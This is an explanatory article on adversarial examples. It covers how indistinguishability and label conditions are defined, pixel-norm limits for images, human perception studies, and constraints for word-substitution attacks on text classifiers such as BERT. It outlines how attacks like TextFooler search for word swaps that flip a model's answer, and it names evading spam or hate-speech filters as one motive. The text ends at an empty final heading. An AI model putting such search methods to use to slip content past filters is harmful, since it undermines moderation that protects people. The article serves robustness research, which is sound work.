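# The indistinguishability requirement for adversarial examples, and why it is hard to verify for text

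## What is an adversarial example, and what does indistinguishability require?

An adversarial example is an input to a machine-learning model that someone has altered so that the model gives a wrong answer, although the right answer has not changed. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018) reproduces the standard illustration, in which a program adds faint, carefully computed noise to a photograph of a panda. People still see a panda, but the model classifies it as a gibbon. Researchers call the alteration a perturbation and the procedure that searches for one an attack. They have since applied the idea to models that classify text, such as film reviews, news articles or messages. One motive is security, since people may reword spam or hate speech to get it past an automatic filter. Another is to test whether a model's accuracy depends on the meaning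 of a text or on words that happen to accompany a certain answer.

The term "adversarial example" has no agreed definition. Goodfellow recounts in *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018) that he coined it while helping to write a 2013 paper, which used it for small, imperceptible changes to an image. He now prefers to count any input that an attacker designs to cause a mistake, whether or not an original exists. This broader definition includes his own photograph of an apple in a mesh bag, which a vision model tagged only as "material". *MagNet* (Meng and Chen, 2017) keeps the narrow definition, under which people should be unable to see any difference between an adversarial example and its normal counterpart. Most work on text also starts from an original and alters it. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) still gives imperceptibility as the traditional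 requirement, but notes that it can be hard to measure for language.

### The definition in symbols

Let f be a classifier, that is, a model that gives every input one label from a fixed list, such as "positive" and "negative". Let x be an original text, x' the altered version, and h(x) the label that people give x. An attack starts from a text that the model gets right, so f(x) = h(x). The altered text then has to meet three requirements:

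- The model's answer changes: f(x') ≠ f(x).
- People cannot tell x' from x. This is the indistinguishability condition.
- People still give the original label: h(x') = h(x). This is the label condition.

The changed answer and the label condition are enough to show that the model has erred. Since h(x') = h(x) = f(x) and f(x') ≠ f(x), we have f(x') ≠ h(x'), so the model has got x' wrong. This derivation doesn't use indistinguishability, but indistinguishability guarantees the label condition without anyone having to check it. If people gave x and x' different labels, they could tell the two apart by those labels, so inputs that people cannot tell apart must get the same label. Jia and Liang note in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems* (2017) that image research relied on this, since a change too small to see cannot change what the picture shows.

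Two people may label the same text differently, and so may one person on two occasions, which complicates the argument a little. Jia and Liang point out that if five groups of three paid online workers answered the same unaltered question, at least one group would probably get it wrong. So h has to represent something more stable than a single reply, usually a majority vote, and even then the implication holds only up to chance variation.

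An alteration can expose a real mistake even when it is obvious. Jia and Liang took Wikipedia paragraphs, each paired with a question, and appended a sentence that resembles the question but does not answer it. One paragraph is about Super Bowl quarterbacks, and the question is who was 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII. The correct answer is John Elway. After the researchers added a sentence about a quarterback called Jeff Dean and his jersey number in "Champ Bowl XXXIV", the model's answer was Jeff Dean. The extra sentence is obvious to anyone who compares the two paragraphs, and it does not change the correct answer. People did only slightly worse when the paragraph contained one such sentence. Their score, which measures the overlap between the given and the correct answer, fell from 92.6 to 89.2.

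If the label condition fails, the changed answer does not show that the model made a mistake. With only two labels, the model must now agree with people, because it began with the label they gave x and both have switched to the other one. With three or more labels, the model may have switched to the wrong one, but we can tell only if we know h(x'), the label people give x'. People may also find x' impossible to label. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) allows for this by including a "garbage class" in its version of h, which it calls a labelling oracle.

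Their broadest definition of an adversarial example is any input deliberately created so that the classifier and the oracle disagree on it, or f(x') ≠ h(x') in the notation above. They add that researchers have found this definition hard to work with because it requires a human to label every altered input. The usual substitute is to allow only small perturbations and assume, without asking a human, that they leave the label unchanged.

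### Two altered film reviews

*Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) includes examples that meet the label condition and others that violate it. Both kinds target BERT, a 2018 language model that the researchers had trained further to judge film reviews.

BERT correctly classifies the review "Skip the film and buy the philip glass soundtrack cd." as negative. When the attack replaces "film" with "films", BERT classifies it as positive. The altered sentence still tells a reader that the critic prefers the soundtrack, so the human label is unchanged, h(x') = h(x), and the model is wrong. A reader who compares the two sentences will find the extra letter in seconds, so strictly speaking the indistinguishability condition fails, even though BERT's error is real. With only the altered sentence, the reader may take the plural for a typo or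 not notice it.

The other review praises a film whose makers "deliver a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride". The attack changes "riveting" to "baffling", "romantic" to "sappy" and "ride" to "motorbike", and BERT's classification changes from positive to negative. Morris and colleagues list the case as a change of meaning. They report no sentiment labels for this sentence, but few readers are likely to call the altered version positive, and some might refuse to label it. If most would label it negative, then BERT's new classification is correct, because the attack has changed the review's sentiment.

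BERT would have been wrong to keep the label "positive". Tramèr and colleagues use the term "invariance adversarial example" for an input that has been changed enough for people to label it differently, while the model's prediction stays the same. In their illustration, changing 20 pixels turns a handwritten 3 into a 5, but a model trained to ignore small changes still classifies it as a 3. Keeping the same prediction after a small change is desirable only if people would also keep the same label.

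### Kinds of alteration, and how an attack searches

Zhang, Sheng and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing*, sort attacks on text by whether they operate on characters, words or sentences. A character-level attack misspells a word so that a person would silently correct it but the model does not recognise it. A word-level attack inserts, deletes or replaces words. A sentence-level attack may paraphrase the whole text or add a sentence to it, as Jia and Liang did.

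Most of the human studies concern word-substitution attacks, which replace words with supposed synonyms until the model errs. TextFooler, the program behind the motorbike, is typical. Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), who present it in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, assume an attacker who can submit texts to the model and read off its answers and confidence scores, but cannot look inside it. The program first deletes each word in turn and records how far the model's confidence in the correct label drops:

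importance of word w = confidence with w − confidence without w

If deleting the word changes the model's answer, the formula also adds the gain in confidence for the new label. The program then takes the words in order of importance. For each one, it looks up as many as 50 near neighbours in a table that represents words as points in space and places synonyms close together. Near neighbours are not always synonyms, as the replacement of "riveting" with "baffling" shows. The program keeps neighbours with the same part of speech and discards any that push an automatic similarity score for the sentence below a threshold. Such tests, which an altered text must pass to count as a success, are called constraints. If any remaining candidates change the model's answer, the program picks the one with the highest similarity score and stops. Otherwise, it keeps the replacement that lowers the model's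 confidence most and moves on to the next word.

In *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples*, Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues (2018) search by keeping a population of altered texts, combining the most promising and mutating the offspring. In one example, they replace "terrible" with "horrific" or "horrifying" throughout a scathing review and make two milder substitutions. The model then rates the review positive with 59.8% confidence, although the review is still plainly negative and so meets the label condition.

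Researchers summarise an attack by its success rate, the share of attacked inputs for which the search finds an alteration that fools the model and passes the constraints. They normally attack only texts that the model classified correctly, so that the attack isn't credited with the model's existing errors. Alzantot and colleagues' attack succeeded on 97% of 1,000 such film reviews and 70% of 500 such sentence pairs. Other papers report the model's accuracy before and after the attack, from which the success rate can be calculated. Jin and colleagues' attack cut BERT's accuracy on short film reviews from 86.0% to 11.5%. Dividing the 74.5-point loss by 86.0 gives a success rate of 86.6%, the figure that Morris and colleagues list for the same attack.

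That calculation uses no human labels. Jin and colleagues say an attack should have "human prediction consistency", and they check for it afterwards on a sample, but their formal criterion requires only that f(x') differ from f(x) and that the similarity score reach its threshold. The motorbike review therefore counts as a success, just as the "horrific" one does.

### Tasks, datasets and annotators

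Two tasks recur in this literature. In sentiment classification, the model decides whether a review is favourable. In entailment, also called natural language inference, it reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither ("neutral"). In *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015) explain the labels to their annotators with the caption "Two dogs are running through a field." "There are animals outdoors" follows from the caption. "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" is neutral because it might be true, and "The pets are sitting on a couch" is a contradiction because it must be false.

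Alzantot and colleagues attack a model on this task. In their example, the first sentence is about a runner wearing purple who strives for the finish line, and the second is about a runner who wants to head for the finish line. The attack changes "runner" to "racer" in the second sentence, and the model's prediction changes from entailment to contradiction. A pedantic reader might object that not every runner is racing and answer "neutral". The label condition would then fail, but the model would still be wrong, because the two sentences don't contradict each other.

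The datasets below supply most of the texts; the lengths are those that Jin and colleagues report.

| Dataset | Texts | Labels | Average length in words |
|---|---|---|---|
| MR | Film-review snippets, mostly one sentence | Positive, negative | 20 |
| IMDB | Full film reviews | Positive, negative | 215 |
| Yelp | Reviews of services | Positive, negative | 152 |
| SNLI | Sentence pairs based on photo captions | Entailment, neutral, contradiction | 8 |
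| MultiNLI | Sentence pairs from speech, fiction and official reports | Entailment, neutral, contradiction | 11 |

*LBA* (2026), which presents an attack for when the attacker can query the model only a few times, still targets BERT on MR and IMDB.

Human annotators stand in for h. Alzantot and colleagues used 20 volunteers, and *LBA* used 10. Jin and colleagues used two university-educated native English speakers for each judging task. Morris and colleagues hired workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and collected ten answers per text. *Word-level Textual Adversarial Attacking as Combinatorial Optimization* (2019) describes a vote among three workers. The largest group was in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2023), which questioned 378 adults with varying command of English.

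Goodfellow objects to treating human judgement as the definition of the right answer. People make mistakes and fall for optical illusions, so he regards human labels as the best available approximation to a standard that exists independently of them. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* makes the related point that if adversarial examples were defined by disagreement with human judgement, none could fool people. That paper uses the label people gave the unaltered image as its reference.

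The objection is strong for photographs, because which animal stood in front of the camera doesn't depend on what anyone later says about the picture. It is weaker for text. The entailment labels were human judgements from the start. The film snippets do have a standard outside the reader, because Pang and Lee (2005), who collected them for *Seeing stars*, labelled each one with the verdict that Rotten Tomatoes recorded for the full review. But that verdict applies only to what the critic wrote. If "riveting" is changed to "baffling", no recorded verdict covers the altered snippet, and only its readers can judge what it now conveys.

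Those readers often disagree, even on unaltered text. Bowman and colleagues had four more annotators label about a tenth of their pairs and accepted a label when at least three of the five votes agreed. All five agreed on 58% of those pairs, about 2% had no accepted label, and an individual vote matched the accepted label 89% of the time. Dyrmishi and colleagues found nearly the same rate for sentiment, where participants gave unaltered reviews the dataset's label 88.78% of the time. Even if an attack changed nobody's reading of any text, individual annotators would still disagree with the recorded label about once in nine answers, so a test of the label condition needs to measure agreement on the original texts as a baseline.

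## Why does the requirement fit images better than text?

The indistinguishability requirement comes from research on images, where a program can alter an input by less than the eye can detect. A digital photograph is a grid of numbers, usually with 256 possible brightness levels for red, green and blue at each pixel. Raising some of those numbers by one level changes the file but not what people see, and written language allows no change that small.

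### How a limit on pixel change came to stand for human perception

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues looked for the smallest change to an image that makes a model give a chosen wrong answer. For a model f, an image x and a wrong label l, they minimised the size of the change r while requiring that f(x + r) = l and that every pixel value stay between 0 and 1. They made a well-known vision model classify a series of pictures as ostriches. The average distortion across 64 pictures was 0.0065 per pixel value, which is less than two of the 256 levels a pixel value can take. They assumed that changes this small do not normally alter what a picture shows.

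Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, fixed the size of the change in advance and looked for the most damaging change within that limit. They reasoned that an ordinary image file discards any detail finer than 1/255 of the brightness range, so a classifier has no good reason to treat two images differently when no pixel differs by that much. They wrote the limit as a norm, a formula that reduces the whole difference between two images to one number:

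‖x' − x‖∞ ≤ ε

The left-hand side is the max norm, the largest change to any single value in the image, and ε is the limit on that change. Their attack moves every value up or down by exactly ε, in whichever direction increases the model's error. For the panda, ε was 0.007, about the smallest step that the image file can record.

Researchers also use other norms. The L2 norm, which Szegedy and colleagues minimised, is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The L0 norm counts the values that changed. Suppose a program changes 10,000 values by 0.01 each. The max norm is 0.01, the L2 norm is 1 and the L0 norm is 10,000. If the program instead turns one black pixel white in a greyscale image, all three norms are 1.

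*Parseval Networks* (2017) requires in words that the altered image be "nearly undistinguishable" from the original for a human annotator, but its formula replaces the annotator with a norm and a limit, ε. A program can therefore check the formula millions of times without a human judge. It can also copy the original label to every image within the limit, which is how Goodfellow and colleagues labeled the altered images they used to train models.

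Researchers still have to choose ε. The *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016), which documents a collection of attack programs, notes that a larger value fools the model more often but makes the change easier for people to detect. Goodfellow and colleagues used 0.25 for handwritten digits, a quarter of the full brightness range. They justified this by saying that people can still read the digits easily. This supports only the label condition, since nobody would mistake those images for the originals.

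### Testing whether people can see the change

Researchers can test the indistinguishability condition directly for images by showing people altered and unaltered images and asking which is which. If people cannot tell them apart, their answers will be no more accurate than guessing.

*An h-space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-shot Personalization* (2025) reports a test of this kind with photographs of faces. Volunteers had to pick out the altered image in a three-choice task, where guessing gives 33%. They were right 35% of the time when pixel changes were limited to 4 levels out of 255, and 60.8% of the time when the limit was 8. The attack met the requirement only at the lower limit.

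*IAP* (2025) tested attacks that alter only a patch of the image. Its 28 participants, all with a background in machine learning, looked at two images side by side and said whether one, both or neither had been altered. They picked out 94.5% of the patches from an older method but only 4.2% of those from a method designed to hide them.

In other studies, participants see one image at a time. In *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026), participants labelled 50 images, half of them altered, as "perturbed" or "clean". They correctly labelled 42% of the altered images at a limit of 16 levels and 27.4% at 8. Those percentages are hard to interpret alone, because participants also mistook some clean images for altered ones, more often at the lower limit.

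### Where the bound and the eye disagree

A limit on pixel change can be too strict. *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) points out that rotating or shifting a photograph slightly produces a large norm, although people hardly see a difference. *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Semantic Manipulation* (2019) measured how often viewers preferred the altered image. A score near 0.5 suggests they saw nothing wrong with it. A standard pixel-noise attack's score fell from 0.497 to 0.332 when it was allowed changes as large as those made by the paper's own two methods. The scores of those two methods fell much less as their changes grew, from 0.476 to 0.437 and from 0.433 to 0.406. Two changes with the same norm can therefore differ greatly in visibility.

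*Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (2019) found that 27 of the 32 papers it surveyed relied on pixel norms. A fifth of the 27 assumed without evidence that the norms match human perception, half followed earlier papers, and the rest gave no reason. The paper's own behavioural study found that no pixel norm fits human perception, and that several alternatives don't either, including a distance computed from a neural network's internal representation.

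*Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020) found more favorable evidence for neural-network distances. One such measure, LPIPS, had a correlation of 0.94 with how easily people spotted the changes made by a range of attacks. A high correlation helps to rank attacks by visibility, but it does not establish an LPIPS value below which people see no change. *RAID* (2025), a collection of altered images for testing detectors of AI-generated pictures, reports LPIPS for its images but declines to call any of the changes imperceptible, even at its lowest limit of 8 levels.

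### Small changes can sway people too

Researchers originally assumed that these changes do not affect people at all. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* tested this with 38 participants. They saw each picture for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by flashes of a noise pattern, and then chose between two labels such as "cat" and "dog". The study used perturbations designed to fool ten vision models at once. Each perturbation changed each pixel by at most 32 levels, which is enough to notice but does not change the label for a person with time to look. As a control, participants also saw pictures to which the same perturbation had been added upside down.

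With cats and dogs, 29 of 35 participants were less accurate on the altered pictures than on the plain ones, and 22 of 35 were less accurate than on the upside-down control. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, describe what appears to be the same experiment and report an error rate 4 to 9 percentage points higher than with the control. In another condition neither label was correct, so a participant might have to call an aeroplane a cat or a dog. People chose the label that the perturbation was aimed at more often than chance. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* therefore rejects imperceptibility as part of the definition, because a change that alters how a person classifies a picture has altered what that person perceives.

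Veerabadran and colleagues then removed the time limit and reduced the changes to between 2 and 16 levels. In one experiment, 389 participants saw two altered versions of the same picture, each pushed towards a different wrong label, and chose which fitted a given label better. For example, they might be asked which of two pictures of an omelette looked more like a cat. At 2 levels, participants chose the version that the perturbation favoured on 52% of trials, against 50% for guessing. A neural network that had not been used to create the changes did so on 85.3%. Participants made relatively few errors when naming what a picture showed, even at 16 levels, so the label condition largely held. But they must have been able to tell the two versions apart slightly better than chance at 2 levels, half the level at which volunteers in the face study were guessing. Whether a change counts as indistinguishable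 therefore depends partly on how sensitive the test is.

Not everyone accepts that people and networks respond alike. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* found that they agreed only weakly on adversarial images, and that agreement fell nearly to chance once the researchers controlled for the choice of images and answer options. Participants seemed to make educated guesses from superficial features such as colour. Veerabadran and colleagues' experiment partly answers this objection, because participants gave different answers about the same pair of images depending on which label the question named.

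*Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo, 2023) reports much stronger effects. Participants saw each picture for 200 milliseconds and chose among nine animal categories. The researchers limited the L2 norm of the changes to 30, a range in which random noise doesn't affect people's answers. Changes computed with an ordinary network also had little effect. But when the researchers used a network trained to resist adversarial examples, about 90% of answers no longer matched the original picture. In a separate experiment, they aimed for a particular category, and participants chose it 60% of the time, compared with about 11% by chance. All these changes were within the same limit, so the norm could not distinguish changes that people ignore from changes that alter their answers.

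These changes are visible, however. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a norm of 30 spread over the 150,528 values in each picture comes to about 0.077 per value, roughly twelve times the average distortion in Szegedy and colleagues' pictures.

### Changes within the limit that alter the correct label

Tramèr and colleagues tried to change the label people give a handwritten digit while staying within the limits researchers commonly use for such images. Their program takes a digit, finds the most similar example of a different digit after small shifts and rotations, and copies as much of the difference as the limit allows. They also edited 50 digits by hand for each type of limit. Forty people then classified 100 digits each, half of them unaltered. An attack counted as successful if at least 70% agreed on a label other than the original.

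| Type of change | Share of digits whose human label changed |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| L0, by program | 55% |
| Max norm 0.3, by program | 21% |
| Max norm 0.3, by hand | 26% |
| Max norm 0.4, by program | 37% |
| Max norm 0.4, by hand | 88% |

One of the models they tested came with a mathematical proof that, for 87% of test digits, it gives the correct answer, defined as the original label, under every change up to a max norm of 0.4. On the digits the program had altered, the model kept the original label 96% of the time but matched the label people now gave only 63% of the time. On the hand-edited digits, it matched people 12% of the time. The proof is valid, but it guarantees the wrong answer wherever the change has turned one digit into another.

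Here the assumption that an image within the limit still shows the same thing is false. This is consistent with the rule that indistinguishable inputs must get the same label, because a change of 0.4 is about 100 brightness levels, which anyone can see.

A better measure of distance would help, but Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding a perfect one is as hard as the classification task itself. A perfect, or "aligned", distance places every input closer to all inputs with its own label than to any input with a different label. Anyone who had such a distance could classify new inputs without error by copying the label of the nearest labelled example. The argument does not depend on pixels, so it also applies to measures of similarity between texts.

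### Text has no change too small to see

Morris and colleagues state that two different sequences of text are "never entirely indistinguishable". Mozes, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), in *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification*, likewise call any change to the words "unavoidably perceptible", which they attribute to text being made of discrete symbols. There is no smaller step between "film" and "films" that an attack could use, and letters have to be easy to tell apart for people to read them. Digital images are discrete too, but their 256 levels are fine enough that people often cannot tell neighbouring ones apart.

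An attack on text also has far fewer places in which to make changes. Goodfellow and colleagues explain the vulnerability of image models with a simple model that multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results. If an attack moves each of n values by ε in the direction of its weight, and the weights have an average size of m, the total shifts by

ε × m × n

No single value moves by more than ε, but the total shift grows with the number of values, n. With 150,528 values and ε = 1/255, the shift is about 590 times the average weight. An attack on a 21-word review has only 21 words to replace and cannot change a word by as little as 1/255, so it has to make a few large changes instead of many tiny ones.

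Researchers can limit the number of changed words, much as the L0 norm limits changed pixels, but any change alters at least one word, and one word can reverse the meaning. One word is also about 5% of a 21-word review. A review that Mozes and colleagues showed their participants ends its verdict with "overall it was not worth watching". Replacing "not" with "well" turns this into a recommendation. Tramèr and colleagues' L0 attack on digits is a close parallel, as its successful examples changed about 26 of 784 pixels on average, or 3.3%.

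The exception is text that looks identical on screen but is encoded differently, so the model receives a different input.

In all other cases, a person who has both versions can find the change by comparing them word for word, though someone skimming two long reviews may miss a single substitution. It is therefore clear before any side-by-side test that careful readers can tell the two texts apart. Taking more care would probably not have helped the volunteers who were guessing about faces at 4 levels.

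Readers who don't see the original may or may not notice the change. Morris and colleagues alter the opening line of a Shakespeare sonnet, "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?" Replacing "summer's" with "winter's" changes the meaning, but a reader who doesn't know the poem has no reason to suspect anything. If "Shall I" becomes "Am I gonna", the meaning survives, but "gonna" looks wrong next to "thee" even to someone who has never read the original. Some image studies also withhold the original. In *SCOOTER* (2025), a framework for human evaluation of altered images, participants rate real and modified pictures on a scale and may never see both versions of the same one. Texts can be tested in the same way, and the results are relevant to ordinary readers, who usually see only one version.

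## What do definitions for text ask for instead?

Careful readers can always find the difference between two texts, so researchers who attack text models need another criterion for which alterations to allow. Tonni, Faustini and Dras (2024), in *Suspiciousness of Adversarial Texts to Human*, note that some earlier work names imperceptibility as a goal without defining it for text. Morris and colleagues argue that the lack of a shared definition makes success rates hard to compare, because an attack can score higher either by searching better or by accepting worse alterations. For example, Jin and colleagues reported a higher success rate for TextFooler than Alzantot and colleagues had reported for their attack, but when Morris and colleagues ran both search methods under the same constraints, TextFooler's succeeded less often.

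### A goal and a set of constraints

Morris and colleagues define a successful attack by a goal function G and constraints C₁ to Cₙ, each of which is either true or false. With f, x and x' as before, x' counts as an adversarial example if all of these are true:

G(f, x'), C₁(x, x'), …, Cₙ(x, x')

G is the attacker's goal for the model's output, such as any wrong label, one particular wrong label or, from a translation program, a translation in which every word has changed. The constraints limit how x' may differ from x. Different attacks need different constraints, but Morris and colleagues sort them into four families and illustrate each with a version of "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?" that violates that kind of constraint.

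| Family | What it requires of x' | A version that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Semantics | It means the same as x | Shall I compare thee to a winter's day? |
| Grammaticality | It is as grammatical as x | Shall I compares thee to a summer's day? |
| Overlap | It shares most of its characters with x | Shall i conpp$haaare thee to a 5umm3r's day? |
| Non-suspicion | It looks unmodified | Am I gonna compare thee to a summer's day? |

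A program can check overlap without human help. One common measure, the Levenshtein distance, is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one text into the other. Turning "summer's" into "winter's" takes four replacements. The garbled line takes nine edits, counting the lower-case "i", although a patient reader can still make out the original. The line whose meaning has changed can therefore pass an overlap constraint that the garbled line fails.

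Word-substitution attacks are meant to satisfy all four families. Attacks that misspell words give up grammaticality, and attacks that paraphrase whole sentences give up overlap with the original text.

The constraints do not include the label condition, h(x') = h(x). Morris and colleagues expect semantics constraints to ensure it in most cases, since changes that preserve a text's meaning usually preserve its correct label.

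### The proposed human thresholds

To check meaning, Morris and colleagues show judges both texts side by side, in random order and with the differences highlighted. Judges rate how much they agree that the changes "preserve the original meaning", from 1 ("Strongly Disagree") to 5 ("Strongly Agree"). The altered text passes if the average rating is at least 4 ("Agree"). Morris and colleagues avoid asking how similar the texts are, because people may call two sentences similar when they share most of their words but mean different things.

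An average can hide disagreement. If eight judges answer 5 and two answer 1, the average is 4.2 and the text passes, even though two of the ten judges strongly disagree that it means the same as the original.

For non-suspicion, judges see a shuffled mix of original and altered texts, one version at a time, and say whether each is real or computer-altered. An altered text passes if the share of judges who call it computer-altered is at most ε_ns, a limit between 0 and 1. Morris and colleagues don't propose a value for this limit.

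The choice of limit affects which snippets pass. Tonni and colleagues reproduce several film-review snippets with the votes of ten judges. Seven judges suspected the altered snippet "the film is restrained by its predictable conspiring and paper lean favours qualities". Five suspected another altered snippet, which contains the words "can't suppose how intolerable the character is". With a limit of 0.5, only the second of these two passes. With a limit of 0.1, both fail, but so does an unaltered snippet that two judges suspected.

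Dyrmishi and colleagues found in their survey that people suspected unaltered reviews 21.43% of the time, and say attacks should aim for that rate. This target applies to a whole collection of texts, whereas ε_ns applies to each text separately.

### Looking alike and meaning the same

Definitions for text can replace imperceptibility with a visual or a semantic requirement. Visual imperceptibility requires the changed text to look almost the same as the original, so that a reader overlooks the change or silently corrects it. Overlap constraints serve this aim. Semantic imperceptibility allows visibly different words as long as the message stays the same, which is the aim of semantics constraints.

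Michel, Li and colleagues give a French example of each in *On Evaluation of Adversarial Perturbations for Sequence-to-Sequence Models*. The original is "Pourquoi faire cela ?" ("Why do this?"). One version of their attack swaps letters inside a word and produces "Puorquoi", which most French readers would still recognise. Another replaces the word with one of its ten nearest neighbours in the translation model's word embeddings. It chooses "interrogez" ("interrogate"), which is spelled correctly but makes the question nonsensical.

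### When the correct output is a translation

Translation has no fixed list of labels to compare, so Michel and colleagues define the requirement through meaning alone. In their definition, the edit has to keep the input's meaning but destroy the meaning of the translation.

Without the first half of the requirement, an attack could replace "he's very adversarial" with "he's very friendly" and count as successful because the translation changed, even though a good translator would also translate the two sentences differently.

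To apply the definition, Michel and colleagues compare each translation with a reference translation y of the original sentence. Let s be a similarity score between 0 and 1. The relative damage to the translation is

d = [s(y, f(x)) − s(y, f(x'))] / s(y, f(x))

or zero if the score doesn't fall. They recommend reporting d together with the similarity between x and x'. When a single number is needed, they add the two and count the attack as successful if

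s(x, x') + d > 1

This is the same as d > 1 − s(x, x'), so the fractional drop in the translation's score has to be larger than the input's loss of similarity. Suppose an alteration leaves the input with a similarity of 0.9 and lowers the translation's score from 0.6 to 0.3. Then d is 0.5, the sum is 1.4 and the attack succeeds. If the change from "adversarial" to "friendly" leaves a similarity of 0.2, and a correct translation of the new sentence also halves the score, the sum is 0.7 and the attack fails.

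Adding the two numbers lets a high value of one make up for a low value of the other. For example, an input similarity of 0.5 and a translation loss of 0.6 add up to 1.1, even though the input has changed considerably. The single score is therefore weaker than the verbal definition.

When people judge the input instead of a program, they use a scale from 0 to 5. A score of 2 means some key information differs, and 3 means only details differ. At both 4 and 5 the meaning is essentially equal, but a 4 means some expressions are unnatural. The top of the scale therefore mixes meaning with fluency, which Morris and colleagues put in separate families.

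### Validity and naturalness

Dyrmishi and colleagues require an adversarial text to be valid and natural. It is valid if people give it the label that the dataset records for the original. This is the label condition, except that it assumes readers would give the original its recorded label. To test that assumption, the researchers also asked participants to label unaltered reviews.

A text is natural if readers believe that a person produced it. The main measure of this is suspicion, which Dyrmishi and colleagues define as the percentage of altered texts that participants call computer-altered. Participants judge each text without seeing its original. Readers can also believe that a text was altered when it wasn't.

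Detectability is the percentage of altered words that participants can point out, again without seeing the original. In one part of the questionnaire, participants who had called a text computer-altered selected as many words as they liked. In another, the researchers told participants how many words had changed and asked them to select exactly that many.

If an attack has altered n of the N words in a text, a participant who picks n words at random will find, on average, n/N of the altered words, or 15% for three altered words in a 20-word review. When participants have to choose a fixed number of words, the natural benchmark for an unnoticeable change is therefore the detectability score expected from guessing, not zero.

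Dyrmishi and colleagues add grammaticality and meaningfulness as possible reasons for suspicion. Participants who see only one text say whether it is grammatical and how clear its meaning is. Participants who see both the original and the altered text say whether the alteration introduced errors and whether it preserved the meaning.

This arrangement treats meaning preservation as part of naturalness, on the hypothesis that texts look more suspicious when their meaning has changed greatly. The connection can only be indirect, because readers who see only the altered text don't know what the original meant.

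### Graded suspicion and closeness

A yes-or-no question treats a small slip and a badly mangled sentence alike. Tonni and colleagues give two altered versions of a film review that begins "graced with the kind of social texture and realism". One changes "graced" to "gaced", which could be an ordinary typo. The other begins "complied with the kind of social textures and lifelike", which few people would write.

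Their scale runs from 1, "very confident" that a human wrote the text and no computer altered it, to 5, very confident that a computer altered it, with 3 meaning uncertain. Readers see one sentence at a time and know from the instructions that an algorithm has changed some of the sentences. The scale measures how sure a reader is, not how much of the text has changed.

Turning these scores into a yes-or-no result still requires choosing a cut-off. The share of altered texts classed as suspicious is 27% if only scores of 4 and 5 count, and 71% if every score above 1 does.

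In *Some Odd Adversarial Perturbations and the Notion of Adversarial Closeness* (2025), the same three researchers define closeness as how similar an altered text seems to its original. Annotators see both texts, with the changed words in colour, and give a score from 1 ("very close") to 5 ("very different"). The researchers point out that a program generating altered texts also has the original, so it can use this comparison.

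An altered text can be close to the original and still look suspicious. One attack changed "a markedly inactive film" to "a markedly idling film". The result scored 1 for closeness, the best possible, but 4 for suspicion, meaning that a computer had probably altered it. The change looks small next to the original, but "idling film" is odd English by itself. The "winter's day" line could get the opposite scores, because it changes the meaning without looking odd.

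### Does the same meaning guarantee the same label?

Preserving a text's meaning also preserves its label if the label depends only on meaning. Let m(x) be the meaning of x, and suppose that people derive their label h(x) from it by some rule g, so that h(x) = g(m(x)). If m(x') = m(x), then h(x') = h(x). Sentiment and entailment come close to this, because people judge both by what the words mean.

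Morris and colleagues describe a task where the argument fails. A model has to classify passages as Modern or Early Modern English, and an attack replaces "why" with "wherefore". The two words are synonyms, but "wherefore" was much more common centuries ago. The swap may therefore preserve the meaning but change the correct label from Modern to Early Modern, in which case the model is right to change its answer too.

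How convincing the example is depends on the passage. One "wherefore" in a page about mobile phones would look like a joke. But if the whole text is "Why did he leave?", the choice between "why" and "wherefore" is the best evidence of its date. The task depends on the text's style, which m(x) doesn't include.

Labels can also depend on facts outside the text. In part of the closeness study, Tonni and colleagues attacked a model that predicts whether a man or a woman wrote a customer review. Rewording a review doesn't change who wrote the original, so the label stays the same even if the meaning changes. Asking readers what the altered review means therefore can't show whether the model's prediction is correct.

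Even for sentiment, the guarantee requires the meaning to stay exactly the same, whereas human thresholds allow approximate agreement. One review that Morris and colleagues list advises people who dislike religious films to stay away, then adds that "this could be a passable date film". TextFooler changes "passable" to "presentable", and BERT's answer changes from negative to positive. Many readers might accept the two words as near-synonyms, but the review was already lukewarm, so a slight change of tone could lead some of them to change the label too.

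The converse is more clearly false, because an edit can change a text's meaning without changing its correct label. Suppose an attack changes "The acting is superb" to "The photography is superb". The sentence now makes a different claim, but it is still positive. A sentiment model that switches its prediction to negative is wrong, yet a strict semantics constraint would exclude the example.

Attacks also produce such cases. One customer review in the closeness study begins "alamo provided great service for our car hire". TextFooler replaces the company's name with "lubbock" and "service" with "serves". The review is still positive, but the praise now goes to a different name.

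Preserving a text's meaning is therefore neither sufficient nor necessary for preserving its label. How often a change in meaning also changes the correct output depends on the task. A binary sentiment label doesn't depend on most of what a review says, so many changes in meaning don't affect it. A translation has to convey nearly everything in the original, so almost any change in meaning changes the correct output.

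### How the criteria compare with the original conditions

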